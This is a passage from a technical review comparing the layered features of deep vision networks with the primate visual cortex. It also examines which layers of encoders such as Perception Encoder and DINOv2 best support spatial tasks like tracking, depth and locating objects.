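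Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) question the original shape-bias score in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets a shape bias of 80%. A network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% gets the same score, although it recognises both far better. The score also depends on which answers are allowed. When convolutional networks could choose among all the ImageNet classes, they named the shape in an average of 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%, which gives a shape bias of 16%. When only the benchmark's own categories counted, the averages were 20% and 30%, which gives a shape bias of 40%.

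Many of the pictures are also hard for people to read. Kim and colleagues had 88 participants identify the shapes and textures. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then built a replacement set of 6,000 pictures that show shapes and textures separately, and agreement rose to 0.98 and 0.80. Convolutional networks correctly named 46% of the new shapes and 63% of the new textures. The shapes and textures come from different categories, so the gap doesn't prove a preference for texture, but these networks can clearly use shape.

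*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a network's intermediate layers can encode shape even when its final answer is based on texture. The conflict test measures which cue determines the answer when shape and texture indicate different classes, which rarely happens in ordinary photographs.

The objections therefore apply mainly to the claim that networks recognise objects by assembling them from parts. They apply much less to the claim that features become more complex with depth, which several independent methods support in both convolutional networks and transformers. The evidence for assembly from parts is a small number of traced circuits, mostly from InceptionV1. These circuits show that training can produce detectors that combine parts in a particular arrangement, but nobody has shown that a whole network works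 this way, or how much of its accuracy depends on such detectors.

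## Comparison with the visual cortex

Hubel and Wiesel found their simple and complex cells in V1, the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. In monkeys and people, the signals most important for recognising objects then travel from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a path called the ventral stream. Along the way, receptive fields grow, and cells respond to more complex patterns and tolerate more variation in how an object appears. A typical V1 cell responds to an edge in one small part of the visual field, while some IT cells respond mainly to faces or to chairs, across many positions and poses.

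Trained networks show much the same progression. Part of the resemblance comes from the design. Yamins and DiCarlo (2016) explain in *Using goal-driven deep learning models to understand sensory cortex* that the filter and nonlinearity in each layer follow a standard description of how a neuron responds to its inputs. But training sets the weights, so the designers don't decide which patterns a layer will detect. If a network and a brain arrived at the same sequence of features independently, that would be some evidence that the sequence suits vision in general and isn't just a product of engineering habits.

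### How to compare a layer with a brain area

No unit in a network corresponds to a particular cell, so researchers usually look for a weighted sum of a layer's values that imitates the cell:

predicted response to image x = b + w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …,

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the layer's values. They fit the weights on one set of images and test the prediction on others. Because a cell responds slightly differently each time it meets the same image, no model can predict it perfectly. If only 60% of the variance in a cell's responses depends on the image, a model that accounts for 30% of the total has explained half of the explainable variance.

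Another method needs no fitted weights. For every pair of images, one calculates how differently the brain area responds to the two, does the same for the layer, and checks whether the two lists of differences have the same order. Here is an invented example with three pictures:

| Pair | Brain area | Late layer | Early layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange bus and blue lorry | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Orange bus and orange (the fruit) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
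| Blue lorry and orange (the fruit) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The late layer ranks the pairs in the same order as the brain area, so their rank correlation is 1. The early layer, which depends mostly on colour, has a rank correlation of −0.5 with the brain area. Both methods test whether two systems separate images in similar ways, but not whether they do so by the same steps.

### Early layers match early areas

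In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at 5,760 pictures. Each picture showed an object from one of eight categories against an unrelated background, and the objects varied widely in position, size and pose.

They first compared thousands of small convolutional networks with random filter weights. The networks differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the receptive fields. Networks that were better at sorting the objects into categories also predicted the IT responses better. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 when an automatic search had optimised the settings for categorisation. No single setting, including receptive field size, predicted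 a network's match to IT nearly as well as its categorisation performance did.

Yamins and colleagues then searched for a stronger network, using pictures of entirely different objects from those in the test pictures. They found one with four layers that categorised the test pictures about as accurately as was possible from the responses of the recorded IT cells. Each successive layer predicted IT better than the one before. The top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at a typical IT site, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. The third layer was the best match for V4, at 51.7%. The researchers used brain data only to fit the final weighted sums, not to build the network.

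The network might match IT simply because both the network and the monkey distinguish the categories. To check this, Yamins and colleagues tested a hypothetical model that always gave the correct category. It predicted IT less well than the network did, and it explained almost nothing in V4.

Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, extended the comparison to the human brain. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, from one person who had viewed 1,870 greyscale photographs. For each voxel, they found which layer of an eight-layer network best predicted its response. The largest layers have almost 148,000 values, far more than the 1,750 photographs available for fitting, so they used a form of regression that penalises large weights.

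| Area | Average best layer | Correlation between predicted and measured responses |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| V2 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| V4 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| LOC (the human counterpart of part of IT) | 4.9 | 0.30 |

The order is clear, but it holds for one person and for only the 13% of voxels that the network could predict better than chance. The predictions also get worse in later areas, and Güçlü and van Gerven think noisier signals there may be part of the reason. Later work has repeated the basic pattern in monkeys. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (2023), for instance, V4 matched the first half of a network's layers better, while IT matched the second half better.

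The order also appears in time. In *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) showed 118 photographs to 15 people and recorded their brains' magnetic fields every millisecond. Using the similarity method, they found that deeper layers of a network trained to recognize objects matched brain activity at later moments. The rank correlation between layer number and the time of the best match was 0.35, which is modest but unlikely to be chance.

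They then tested whether this order came from the architecture or from training. An untrained network with the same architecture also resembled the brain to some extent, and it matched V1 better than the trained one did, but its order in time was reversed, with a correlation of about −0.6. Networks trained on randomly labelled pictures showed no order in time, while a network trained to classify scenes had a correlation of 0.44. Stacking layers is therefore not enough to produce the order, and training has to involve real categories or something similar. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) found a similar result in single cells. V4 matched a higher layer than V1 for most training tasks, but both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network and for a few training tasks, including edge detection.

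### Accurate models without the order

A model may not need to process images in the same order as the brain to predict the brain's responses well. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, tested this by training networks directly on brain responses. The data came from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in a high-resolution fMRI scanner, for a total of 213,000 trials.

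"Hierarchy" can mean at least three things here, and St-Yves and colleagues tested for each:

- V4's features take more nonlinear steps to compute than V1's.
- V1's features are a necessary stage on the way to V4's.
- V4 combines information from a wider region of the image than V1 does.

They trained two kinds of network. One was a single chain of layers that predicted V1, V2, V3 and V4 together. The other had four separate chains, each trained on only one area, so the chain for V4 did not have to model V1. In both, each voxel's prediction could use any layer of its chain. As a benchmark, they predicted the voxels in the same way from AlexNet, which had been trained only to classify objects.

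The single chain predicted brain responses better than AlexNet in 80% of voxels on average. The four separate chains did about as well as the single chain in V1 to V3, and better in 68% of the V4 voxels. The four chains had more weights in total, however, and when St-Yves and colleagues made the two designs equal in size, neither had a clear advantage.

To find out which layers mattered, the researchers measured how much accuracy the model lost without the lower half of its layers. If the full model has an accuracy of 0.5 and the upper half alone reaches 0.2, the lower half's unique contribution is 0.3, or 60% of the full accuracy. In AlexNet and the single chain, this share fell from about 60% in V1 to about 30% in V4, the familiar order. In the separate chains, it was about 75% in V1 to V3 and above 90% in V4. Most of the V4 chain's accuracy thus depended on its lower layers, and V4 did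 not need more steps than V1.

St-Yves and colleagues also tested whether a network for one area could be reused for another. If V4's features are built from V1's, a network that models V4 should also contain the features needed to predict V1, but a network that models V1 should do badly on V4. They froze each network, fitted new weighted sums for the other areas, and calculated an index that is 1 if reuse works only in the expected direction and 0 if direction makes no difference. The index was 1.0 for AlexNet, 0.9 for the single chain and 0.3 for the separate chains.

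The only hierarchy that appeared in every model was the growth of receptive fields from V1 to V4. This growth may also explain why ordinary networks match the visual areas to their layers in order. In a single chain, later layers take in more of the image, so a model trained to predict the areas will tend to place those with larger receptive fields in later layers. The features then form a sequence even if predicting the areas' responses doesn't require one.

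The separate chains are not a plausible model of how the brain is wired. As St-Yves and colleagues point out, removing V1 from a brain would eliminate activity in V2 to V4, while removing the V1 chain from their model would leave the other chains untouched. Each chain is also a network with several layers, so the result doesn't show that one can predict V4 without depth. It also leaves out IT, where features are most complex and one would expect a hierarchy to matter most. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* reports that networks trained only on fMRI responses also predict some higher areas about as well as networks trained on tasks, but it compared accuracy, not order. Even the best models of V1 to V4 accounted for only 37% to 78% of the explainable variance, depending on the person and the area, so a hierarchy might still help explain the rest.

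Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, dispute the matching of early layers to early visual areas. They argue that two systems can vary together in ways that have nothing to do with recognising objects. They proposed a stricter test, which replaces a layer's values with brain activity and checks whether the rest of the network can identify the object. They fitted a linear map from a brain area's responses to the layer's values, applied it to the area's responses to a new picture, and ran the remaining layers of VGG-16 on the result.

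Sexton and Love found that, in two human fMRI datasets, every area they tested could drive the network to above-chance accuracy, and every area, even V1, worked best when connected to a late layer. Recordings from V4 and IT in monkeys gave the same pattern. They think that IT sends information about the object's category back to earlier areas. Consistent with this, V4's overall firing first helped predict IT's, but the information useful for recognition went first from IT to V4.

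Coarse recordings could also produce part of this result. The first layer of VGG-16 has more than 3 million values that encode fine detail, and an fMRI signal that averages over many cells can hardly supply them. Sexton and Love reply that anyone who claims an area corresponds to an early layer needs data good enough to show it. Their reply is a fair reason to doubt the claim, but it doesn't establish that V1 works like a late layer. The feedback does suggest that a network in which signals only move forward leaves out something the cortex does.

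### Position, size and pose in IT

In 2016, Hong and colleagues reported that an object's position, size and pose were all easier to read out from IT than from earlier areas, including V4. They fitted linear classifiers and regressions to responses recorded while macaques viewed objects on cluttered backgrounds. The result suggests that IT does not achieve its tolerance by discarding position, even though the traditional account has the ventral stream identify objects and a separate pathway, the dorsal stream, locate them. In a network trained only to categorise objects, the top hidden layer likewise gave the best readings of every property they tested.

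Inferior temporal cortex (IT) gets most of its visual input from V4, so, like a later layer of a network, it can add little information about an object's position but can make that information easier to use. Suppose an object's edge is at position 3 in a row of seven, and the background has edges at positions 1 and 6. A channel that detects edges responds at all three positions, and a linear readout that multiplies each response by its position and adds the results gives 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. If the background's edges move to positions 2 and 7, the readout gives 12, although the object hasn't moved. The same readout from a later channel that responds only to the object gives 3 both times. Finding an object's position on a cluttered background therefore depends on first separating the object from everything else, which is also a large part of recognising it.

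Cells in later areas still lose some information. *Prune and distill* (Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues, 2022) compared VGG-16 with recordings from four visual areas in rats. Earlier work on the same recordings had found that single cells carry less information about an object's brightness and contrast in each successive area. In VGG-16, information about brightness fell from the first layer onwards. Information about contrast peaked in the third convolutional layer and information about edge orientation in the fifth, and both then dropped below their levels in an untrained network.

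Muratore and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the responses in each rat visual area, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the responses vary. This dimension rose from V1 to the third area and fell in the fourth, similar to the typical pattern across the layers of deep networks. They interpret the rise as the removal of simple features, such as brightness, that would otherwise dominate the responses.

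Information that is scarce in single cells may still be available from many cells together. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports decoding edge orientation from fMRI patterns at every stage of the macaque ventral stream, including IT. Whether later stages lose simple features therefore depends on whether one examines single units or the whole population.

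If IT represents position and pose as well as category, tasks other than recognising objects may also produce features like IT's. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*. They used computer-generated pictures, each showing one object from one of 117 categories in a random position and pose against a random background. They trained ResNet-50s on the same pictures but with different targets, then used Brain-Score, a public benchmark scored from 0 to 1, to measure how well each network predicted recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT.

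| What the network learned to estimate | Score, averaged over four areas |
|---|---|
| Distance of the object from the camera | 0.399 |
| Category of the object | 0.412 |
| All the spatial properties and categories | 0.411 |
| Category, in ImageNet photographs | 0.430 |

A network trained only to output the object's distance reached 97% of the score of a network trained on everything. Among networks trained only on categories, though, the score rose with the number of categories. Within each spatial task, networks that performed better also matched the brain better, so the correlation that Yamins and colleagues found for categorisation also holds for spatial tasks.

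Xie and colleagues also found that the networks' early and middle layers were very similar, whatever property they were trained to estimate, while the last layers differed. This seems to be partly because the properties a network wasn't trained to estimate also varied in the training pictures. A network that estimates distance has to do so for many kinds of object, so it learns to represent the objects too.

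The similar scores could also mean that the benchmark misses real differences. Xie and colleagues suspect that current measures are insensitive to many subtle differences. Cichy and colleagues' untrained network achieved a partial match, which suggests that some of any such score comes from the architecture. The networks trained on spatial properties also agreed less well with primates' behaviour, although the behavioural test involved only categorisation. Still, the results make a good match with the ventral stream weaker evidence that the stream evolved to recognise objects.

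### A hierarchy learned without a task

All of these networks learned from labels, spatial measurements or brain data. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) uses no task and applies efficient coding to an 11-layer network. Efficient coding is the theory that neurons adapt to carry as much information as they can about natural stimuli, within biological limits. Researchers have mostly applied it to the retina and V1.

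Each layer first applies nine fixed filters to every channel. Eight are wavelets at different orientations, like those in the scattering transform, and one is a blur. This turns the three channels of a colour image into 27, and 64 channels into 576. The layer then compresses the result with 1×1 filters, which mix the channels at each position. These filters contain the only weights the network learns. Every other layer halves the height and width of the grid. The number of channels grows from 27 to 512, then falls to 256.

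The learning rule is principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of channels that vary most across images. Suppose two channels deviate from their averages by (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on four images. Their total squared deviation is 20, with 16 along the direction in which both channels rise together and 4 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Keeping only the first direction replaces two channels with one and preserves 80% of the variance. Passi and colleagues applied this rule one layer at a time, starting nearest the image, without labels or backpropagation.

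After the network had learned from 10,000 photographs, its early layers responded to edges and colours and its later ones to textures, shapes and objects. To test whether people could recognise the features in the last layer, Passi and colleagues took the photographs that activated a channel most and those that activated it least. Participants saw 24 photographs from one of these groups and chose which of two further sets matched them, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

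| Network | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% |
| Principal components in the last layer only | 60% |
| Principal components in every layer | 87% |
| Trained with labels on a million photographs | 96% |

Compressing only the last layer did worse than no training at all, so the features must depend on learning at successive layers. The test covered only the 50 channels with the greatest variance, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining channels people would recognise.

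Passi and colleagues also predicted fMRI responses in higher areas of the ventral stream, using the same dataset as St-Yves and colleagues. The network that had learned without labels did much better than an untrained one. Then training it on labelled photographs improved the predictions further, but only from about the sixth layer onwards. With just 1,000 labelled photographs, one per category, this combination clearly beat training with labels alone. With 10,000, the two did about equally well.

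A recognition task therefore doesn't seem necessary for features to progress from edges to textures and shapes, or to resemble the brain's to some degree. The statistics of photographs are enough, at least when the designer supplies the wavelets. The later layers still benefit from a task, and Passi and colleagues write that labels remain necessary for strong classification and for the best predictions of brain activity. This fits the theories of learning described earlier, in which labels help determine which combinations of features a network treats alike. The shrinking grid was also part of the design, so the experiment didn't test whether the same features would emerge at full resolution.

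## Whether the final features are the ones a task needs

Engineers who reuse a trained network usually take the features at its end. In the network that Hong and colleagues compared with IT, these features worked even for estimating an object's position, size and pose. Later studies of larger networks have often found that features from well before the end work best, particularly for tasks that depend on exact positions.

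### Three ways to test a layer

There are three ways to test whether a layer's features suit a task. The presence test checks whether the features contain the information the task needs, in any form. The readability test checks whether a simple probe, such as a weighted sum, can extract that information. The few-examples test checks whether a model can learn the task from those features with little data.

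Suppose an object sits in one of eight cells in a row, and the task is to report the cell's number. Here are four possible outputs of a layer:

| Output for cells 1 to 8 | Position present? | Readable by a weighted sum? | Cells the learner must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average over the row, 1/8 every time | no | no | no number is enough |
| One scrambled number: 5, 2, 8, 1, 7, 4, 6, 3 | yes | no | all eight, using a lookup table |
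| Eight channels, one for each cell | yes | yes | all eight |
| One number in order: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | yes | yes | any two |

With eight channels, one for each cell, a probe with the weights 1 to 8 gives the right answer, but it learns each weight only from examples in the corresponding cell. If a single number represents the cells in order instead, the probe has only one weight and a constant, which two examples can fix.

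No layer in a simple chain can add information about the image, so a later layer can do better than an earlier one only on the readability and few-examples tests. Readability also depends on the probe. A lookup table recovers the scrambled number perfectly, so the information may still be there when a probe fails.

This happened on a large scale in Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla's *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026). They built vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, by linking a frozen image encoder to a language model through a small network called a connector. They trained the connector and the language model. The model with one encoder, a transformer already trained to detect objects, scored 24.6 on RefCOCO, a benchmark in which a system has to find the object that a phrase describes. The score rose to 65.7 when the connector had three layers instead of two. The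 encoder's output was identical in both cases, so the smaller connector had failed to pass on information that the output contained.

The size of the connector was only one obstacle. Another encoder scored 29.1 on 1333×800-pixel pictures and 61.5 on 512×512 ones, even though the smaller pictures gave the language model only a quarter as many positions. With a third encoder, the larger connector raised the score only from 28.4 to 31.5.

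Information that a probe can read may still not help with a task. Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, tested ten frozen networks on video from a camera moving through indoor scenes. In one test, a probe had to predict which way the camera should move to reach a goal shown in a picture. Changing the goal turned the predicted direction by 30 to 46 degrees, but giving the probe the correct goal didn't reliably bring the camera closer to it.

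The ranking of the networks also changed with the task. Probes estimated the visible scene's depth more accurately from DINOv2 than from VideoMAE, a network trained on video. But when the probes had to point to an object that had left the view, their error was 65° with DINOv2 and 36° with VideoMAE. Accuracy on this task correlated with how well a probe could estimate the camera's position and direction, and much less with how well it could estimate depth or tell visible objects apart.

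### How well features transfer

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) split ImageNet's classes into two halves, trained an eight-layer network on one half, and reused its first layers for the other. The first two layers transferred almost without loss. Later layers did worse, partly because they had specialised in the original classes and partly because copying separated layers that had adjusted to each other. Transfer was worse when one half held man-made things and the other natural ones. But if the copied layers could go on learning, the network beat one trained from scratch. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019) compared 16 networks on 12 datasets and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.99 for frozen final features. But some training techniques that raised ImageNet accuracy made the final features worse for other tasks, and pretraining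 helped little on two datasets of car and aircraft models. In the same year, He, Girshick and Dollár showed that object detectors trained from scratch for long enough could match pretrained ones, even with only about 10,000 images, though they did much worse with 1,000.

These results mostly concern categories, and the studies that reused features without further training usually took them from the end of the network. Blumer, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Using a Cross-Task Grid of Linear Probes to Interpret CNN Model Predictions*, compared layers over a wider range of tasks. They trained 93 copies of Inception V3, a successor of InceptionV1, on photographs of the retina. Each copy learned to predict a different variable, such as age, blood pressure, or whether the photograph showed a left or a right eye. They then took each copy's output at 19 depths, averaged it over all spatial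 positions, and fitted a linear probe for every variable, about 164,000 probes in all.

The probes' accuracy usually rose up to the middle layers and then fell, but when a probe predicted the same variable that its network had learned, accuracy levelled off or kept rising to the end. All the copies had the same architecture and reduced their resolution at the same points, so the differences in their last layers must come from what they learned to predict. This is evidence about specialisation in general, and only indirectly about spatial detail, because averaging over the grid removes the arrangement of features and most of the variables describe the patient rather than the position of anything.

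Training a network on a task doesn't guarantee the best features for that task. Blumer and colleagues found that networks trained to predict sex or testosterone from retinal images gave better features for predicting height than a network trained on height. Height is hard to predict from the retina, and they suggest that the network trained on it therefore had little to learn from.

Sax, Emi and colleagues applied the few-examples test in *Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies* (2018). They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to train agents to move through simulated copies of real buildings. Some agents received raw pixels, and others features from a frozen ResNet-50 without its final averaging step, so the features kept their grid. The agents with features learned much faster and performed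 better in buildings they hadn't seen.

Sax and colleagues chose from 20 frozen networks, all trained with the same settings on indoor pictures but each for a different vision task. Features from the network that estimated depth worked well for exploring a building but not for finding a wooden crate, and the reverse was true of features from the network that classified objects. "Mid-level" in the paper's title refers to the vision tasks, not to middle layers, so the comparison is between the final features of different networks.

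### Layers of a network that never shrinks its grid

A standard vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps the same grid of patches in every layer. If spatial detail became hard to read only because of downsampling, it should stay readable through the last layer of these networks.

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, tested this with a 12-layer transformer trained only to classify photographs. The transformer kept 196 patches with 768 values each in all layers. At every layer, one linear probe predicted from a single patch's values whether an object's boundary ran through the patch, and another probe estimated how far away the surface in the patch was. The boundary probes were trained on 200 pictures and the depth probes on 675 indoor pictures.

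| Layer | Boundaries (average precision, higher is better) | Depth (average error) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any attention) | 0.456 | 1.13 m |
| 3 | 0.817 | 1.08 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.88 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.88 m |
| 12 (last) | 0.617 | 0.99 m |
| 12, in a network with random weights | 0.593 | 1.09 m |

Average precision measures how well the probe ranks boundary patches above the rest, and guessing would score about 0.34 here. Both properties are easiest to read from the middle layers. By the last layer, the trained network's features are hardly better than a random network's for detecting boundaries, although the grid is as fine as in earlier layers.

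Sanghavi describes a hierarchy in which boundaries are most readable at layer 5 and depth at layer 8. The depth errors at those two layers are the same to four decimal places on the study's scale, so the results don't establish which peaks first. Boundaries do become readable at earlier layers, since their score was already close to its best at layer 3, where depth error had barely improved.

Sanghavi also tried a larger probe, with 197,000 parameters instead of the linear probe's 769. On the last layer, its depth error was 1.26 m, compared with 0.99 m for the linear probe. The larger probe can compute anything the smaller one can, so it must have overfitted the 675 training pictures. A more flexible probe is a better test of whether the features contain the information only if it has enough examples to learn from.

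Sanghavi traced the depth information by replacing only the part of each patch's values that the depth probe uses with the corresponding part from another picture. After a replacement at layer 8, 76% of the effect on the probe's predictions remained at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12, so later layers partly overwrite the depth information and compute it again. Sanghavi measured the effect on the probes and not on the predicted class, so this doesn't show that the classifier uses depth.

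Networks that learn from captions behave in a similar way. In *Blind to Position, Biased in Language*, An, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied encoders that place a picture close to its description in a shared space. They cut a picture into tiles and shuffled them, ran both versions through the encoder, and put the features of the shuffled version back in their original order. If a layer's features for a tile depend only on that tile, the two sets of features should match. The match got steadily worse in the middle layers, but the final embedding hardly changed. A poor match can also mean that a tile's features depend on its neighbours, so the test shows that the middle layers are sensitive to layout, but not necessarily that they record position.

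An and colleagues then used the middle layers to outline the object that a phrase describes, without any further training. These layers contained the object's position, but at several of them, under the usual comparison of pictures with text, the patches showing the object were less similar to the phrase than the background was. The researchers therefore had to reverse the sign of the features first. With CLIP, a widely used encoder of this kind, the overlap with the correct outline was 2 to 6 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than with the best earlier method that needed no training.

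### Perception Encoder

*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of layers. Its largest network is a transformer with 50 layers, about 1.9 billion parameters and a grid of 32×32 positions at every layer. The network learned to pick out each picture's caption from many others. This objective, called contrastive training, uses only one summary vector per picture.

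Bolya and colleagues froze the network and used its layers in turn as the input for several downstream tasks. For most tasks, they trained a decoder on top of the chosen layer. For tracking, which means following an object through a video, they trained nothing and matched each patch with the most similar patches in other frames. Tracking worked best with layer 32, depth estimation with layer 39, object detection with a layer around 40, and semantic segmentation with layer 44. The tracking score fell from 56.8 at layer 32 to 42.8 at the last layer.

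The tracking peak comes from a change in attention after layer 32. Up to that layer, each patch attended mainly to nearby patches. From layer 33 onwards, every patch also attended to a few background patches, which Bolya and colleagues call global tokens and which seem to collect information about the whole picture. These tokens don't help tracking, which depends on matching individual patches. Detection and depth estimation have trained decoders that can use this information, which would explain why those tasks peak later. Bolya and colleagues describe the layers from 33 onwards as a decoder that the network builds for its own training task.

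They also compared networks trained in different ways, all of them plain transformers with a constant grid. Each table entry gives the best layer's score, that layer's number in brackets, and the last layer's score.

| Network | What it learned from | Tracking | Segmentation | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMv2, 24 layers | writing captions | 54.7 (13), 29.3 | 41.6 (20), 31.9 | 0.311 (16), 0.326 |
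| SigLIP, 27 layers | matching captions | 48.7 (16), 36.3 | 40.1 (22), 38.3 | 0.339 (21), 0.369 |
| Perception Encoder, 50 layers | matching captions | 56.8 (32), 42.8 | 41.5 (44), 38.6 | 0.249 (39), 0.309 |
| DINOv2, 40 layers | pictures alone | 58.5 (40), 58.5 | 48.7 (37), 48.4 | 0.279 (27), 0.290 |

The three networks that learned from captions lose between a quarter and almost half of their tracking score by the last layer. DINOv2, whose training includes predicting the features of hidden patches, loses none. But on questions about text in pictures, DINOv2's features are best in the middle of the network and much worse at the end. The networks also differ in size and training data, so we can't attribute the whole contrast in the table to the training objective.

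A stronger test starts from one trained network and changes only what it learns next. Bolya and colleagues kept Perception Encoder's architecture and grid, and continued to train it so that its last layer would reproduce both layer 41's output from before this training and a map of which patches belong together. They computed the map from the outlines drawn by SAM 2.1, a model that separates objects from their surroundings. Afterwards, the last layer was the best for tracking, scoring 61.5, and the second-to-last was the best for segmentation.

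Neither target was enough alone. Training towards layer 41 improved the last layer at detection, depth and segmentation but fell short on tracking. Training towards the SAM 2.1 maps improved tracking but made the last layer worse at all the other tasks.

In a separate experiment, Bolya and colleagues trained the encoder together with a language model on captions and on questions about pictures and documents. The last layer then became the best one for every kind of language task they tested, including finding the object a phrase describes, even though the training data contained no examples of that task.

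### Stage 3 against stage 4

Later layers in a hierarchical backbone have coarser grids as well as different features. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla used several such backbones, all trained to classify ImageNet images, as frozen encoders for a language model. Each has four stages with the same grid sizes as ResNet-50's. For a 224×224 image, stage 3 gives the language model 196 positions, as many as a standard vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, and stage 4 gives it 49.

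The table shows average scores for locating objects from phrases and for answering questions. T marks the smallest version of each backbone, and L and L2 mark the largest.

| Backbone | Locating, stage 3 | Locating, stage 4 | Questions, stage 3 | Questions, stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxViT-T | 15.8 | 8.7 | 58.8 | 54.9 |
| MaxViT-L | 10.8 | 7.5 | 57.3 | 55.3 |
| MambaVision-T | 21.0 | 20.0 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
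| MambaVision-L2 | 31.2 | 18.3 | 56.9 | 59.3 |

In every row, stage 3 is better than stage 4 for locating objects, though only slightly for MambaVision-T. For answering questions, the better stage depends on the backbone. MambaVision does better with stage 4, even though stage 4 gives the language model a quarter as many positions.

These figures can't show whether stage 4 locates objects badly because it has fewer positions or because its features are different. Doubling the picture's width and height to 448 pixels would give stage 4 the same 196 positions. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla report that stage 4 often still did worse than stage 3 with larger pictures and a comparable number of positions, so they think the features themselves are part of the reason. They suggest that stage 4 is more abstract and that stage 3 keeps more spatial detail.

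Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla blame the classification objective for much of the loss. In MaxViT, ImageNet accuracy rose from 83.4% in the smallest version to 84.9% in the largest, while the stage-3 score for locating objects fell from 15.8 to 10.8. A standard vision transformer showed the same pattern. They argue that a larger network fits the classification objective more closely and keeps less information that doesn't help with classification. But MambaVision got better at locating objects as it grew.

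### The grid or the training objective

The studies differ in whether the network shrinks its grid, and in whether it learns only from one answer for the whole image or also from individual positions.

| | Objective for the whole picture | Objective that includes individual positions |
|---|---|---|
| Grid shrinks | MaxViT locates objects worse from stage 4 than from stage 3 | no matched comparison of layers in these studies |
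| Grid stays the same | boundaries, depth and tracking get worse by the last layer | DINOv2 and the retrained Perception Encoder lose little or nothing |

Downsampling can't be the only reason that spatial information becomes hard to read, because plain transformers lose this information without downsampling. The main other candidate is the training objective. The best evidence for this is the retrained Perception Encoder, in which changing only the objective moved the best layer for tracking to the end of the network. The retinal networks also support this explanation, because their last layers differed only in what they had learned to predict.

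Contrastive training can't be the only cause of global tokens. Bolya and colleagues cite earlier work that found them in all modern vision transformers above a certain size, and SAM 2.1 has them too. Some of the loss in late layers may therefore come from how large transformers work.

A network can also lose information after its last layer, when it averages its grid into one vector. *SpaRRTa* (Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) studied this with computer-generated scenes in which the correct answer is always known. A probe on a frozen encoder had to identify whether one object was to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another. The encoders stored these relations mainly in the features of individual patches, and global pooling largely obscured them. Probes that learned which patches to combine recovered much more. So although Islam and colleagues found that absolute position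 can survive averaging when the channels encode it, relations between several objects may not. Encoders trained without labels or text did better than those trained on labels or captions, which also suggests that the training objective matters.

A direct test would train all four combinations in the table on the same pictures, with similar numbers of parameters and several random starts for each. The same probes would then read boundaries, depth and object positions from every layer. The hierarchical networks would need larger pictures when their later stages are tested, so that every probe has the same number of positions. If both the shrinking grid and the objective matter, the network that shrinks its grid and learns from whole-picture labels should lose the most of this information, and the plain network that learns from individual positions should lose the least. If only the objective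 matters, networks with the same objective should lose about the same amount, whether or not their grids shrink.

Sanghavi proposes part of this experiment, running the same layer-by-layer probes on transformers trained without labels. That would compare training objectives more cleanly than the existing table of different networks, but it would not test the effect of shrinking the grid.

### When the final features are enough

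The final features are usually good for recognition, as Kornblith and colleagues' comparison suggests. A linear classifier on Perception Encoder's final features labels 89.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 86.5% for DINOv2, even though the same features do badly at tracking. The contrastive objective rewards features that summarize the picture well, and naming its category is one way of summarizing it.

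Tasks that depend more on meaning than on exact position also lose less. In Perception Encoder, the last layer's segmentation score is only 3 points below the best layer's, and in SigLIP the gap is under 2 points. Bolya and colleagues also connected three different layers to a language model and compared the results:

| Layer | Captions | General questions | Questions about text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
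| 41 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 65.5 |
| 47 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 65.9 |
| 50 (last) | 116.7 | 76.5 | 56.6 |

The language model wrote its best captions using features from the last layer, and it answered general questions about equally well using either of the last two layers tested. On questions about text and charts, which require reading small details, it scored 9 points lower with the last layer than with layer 47.

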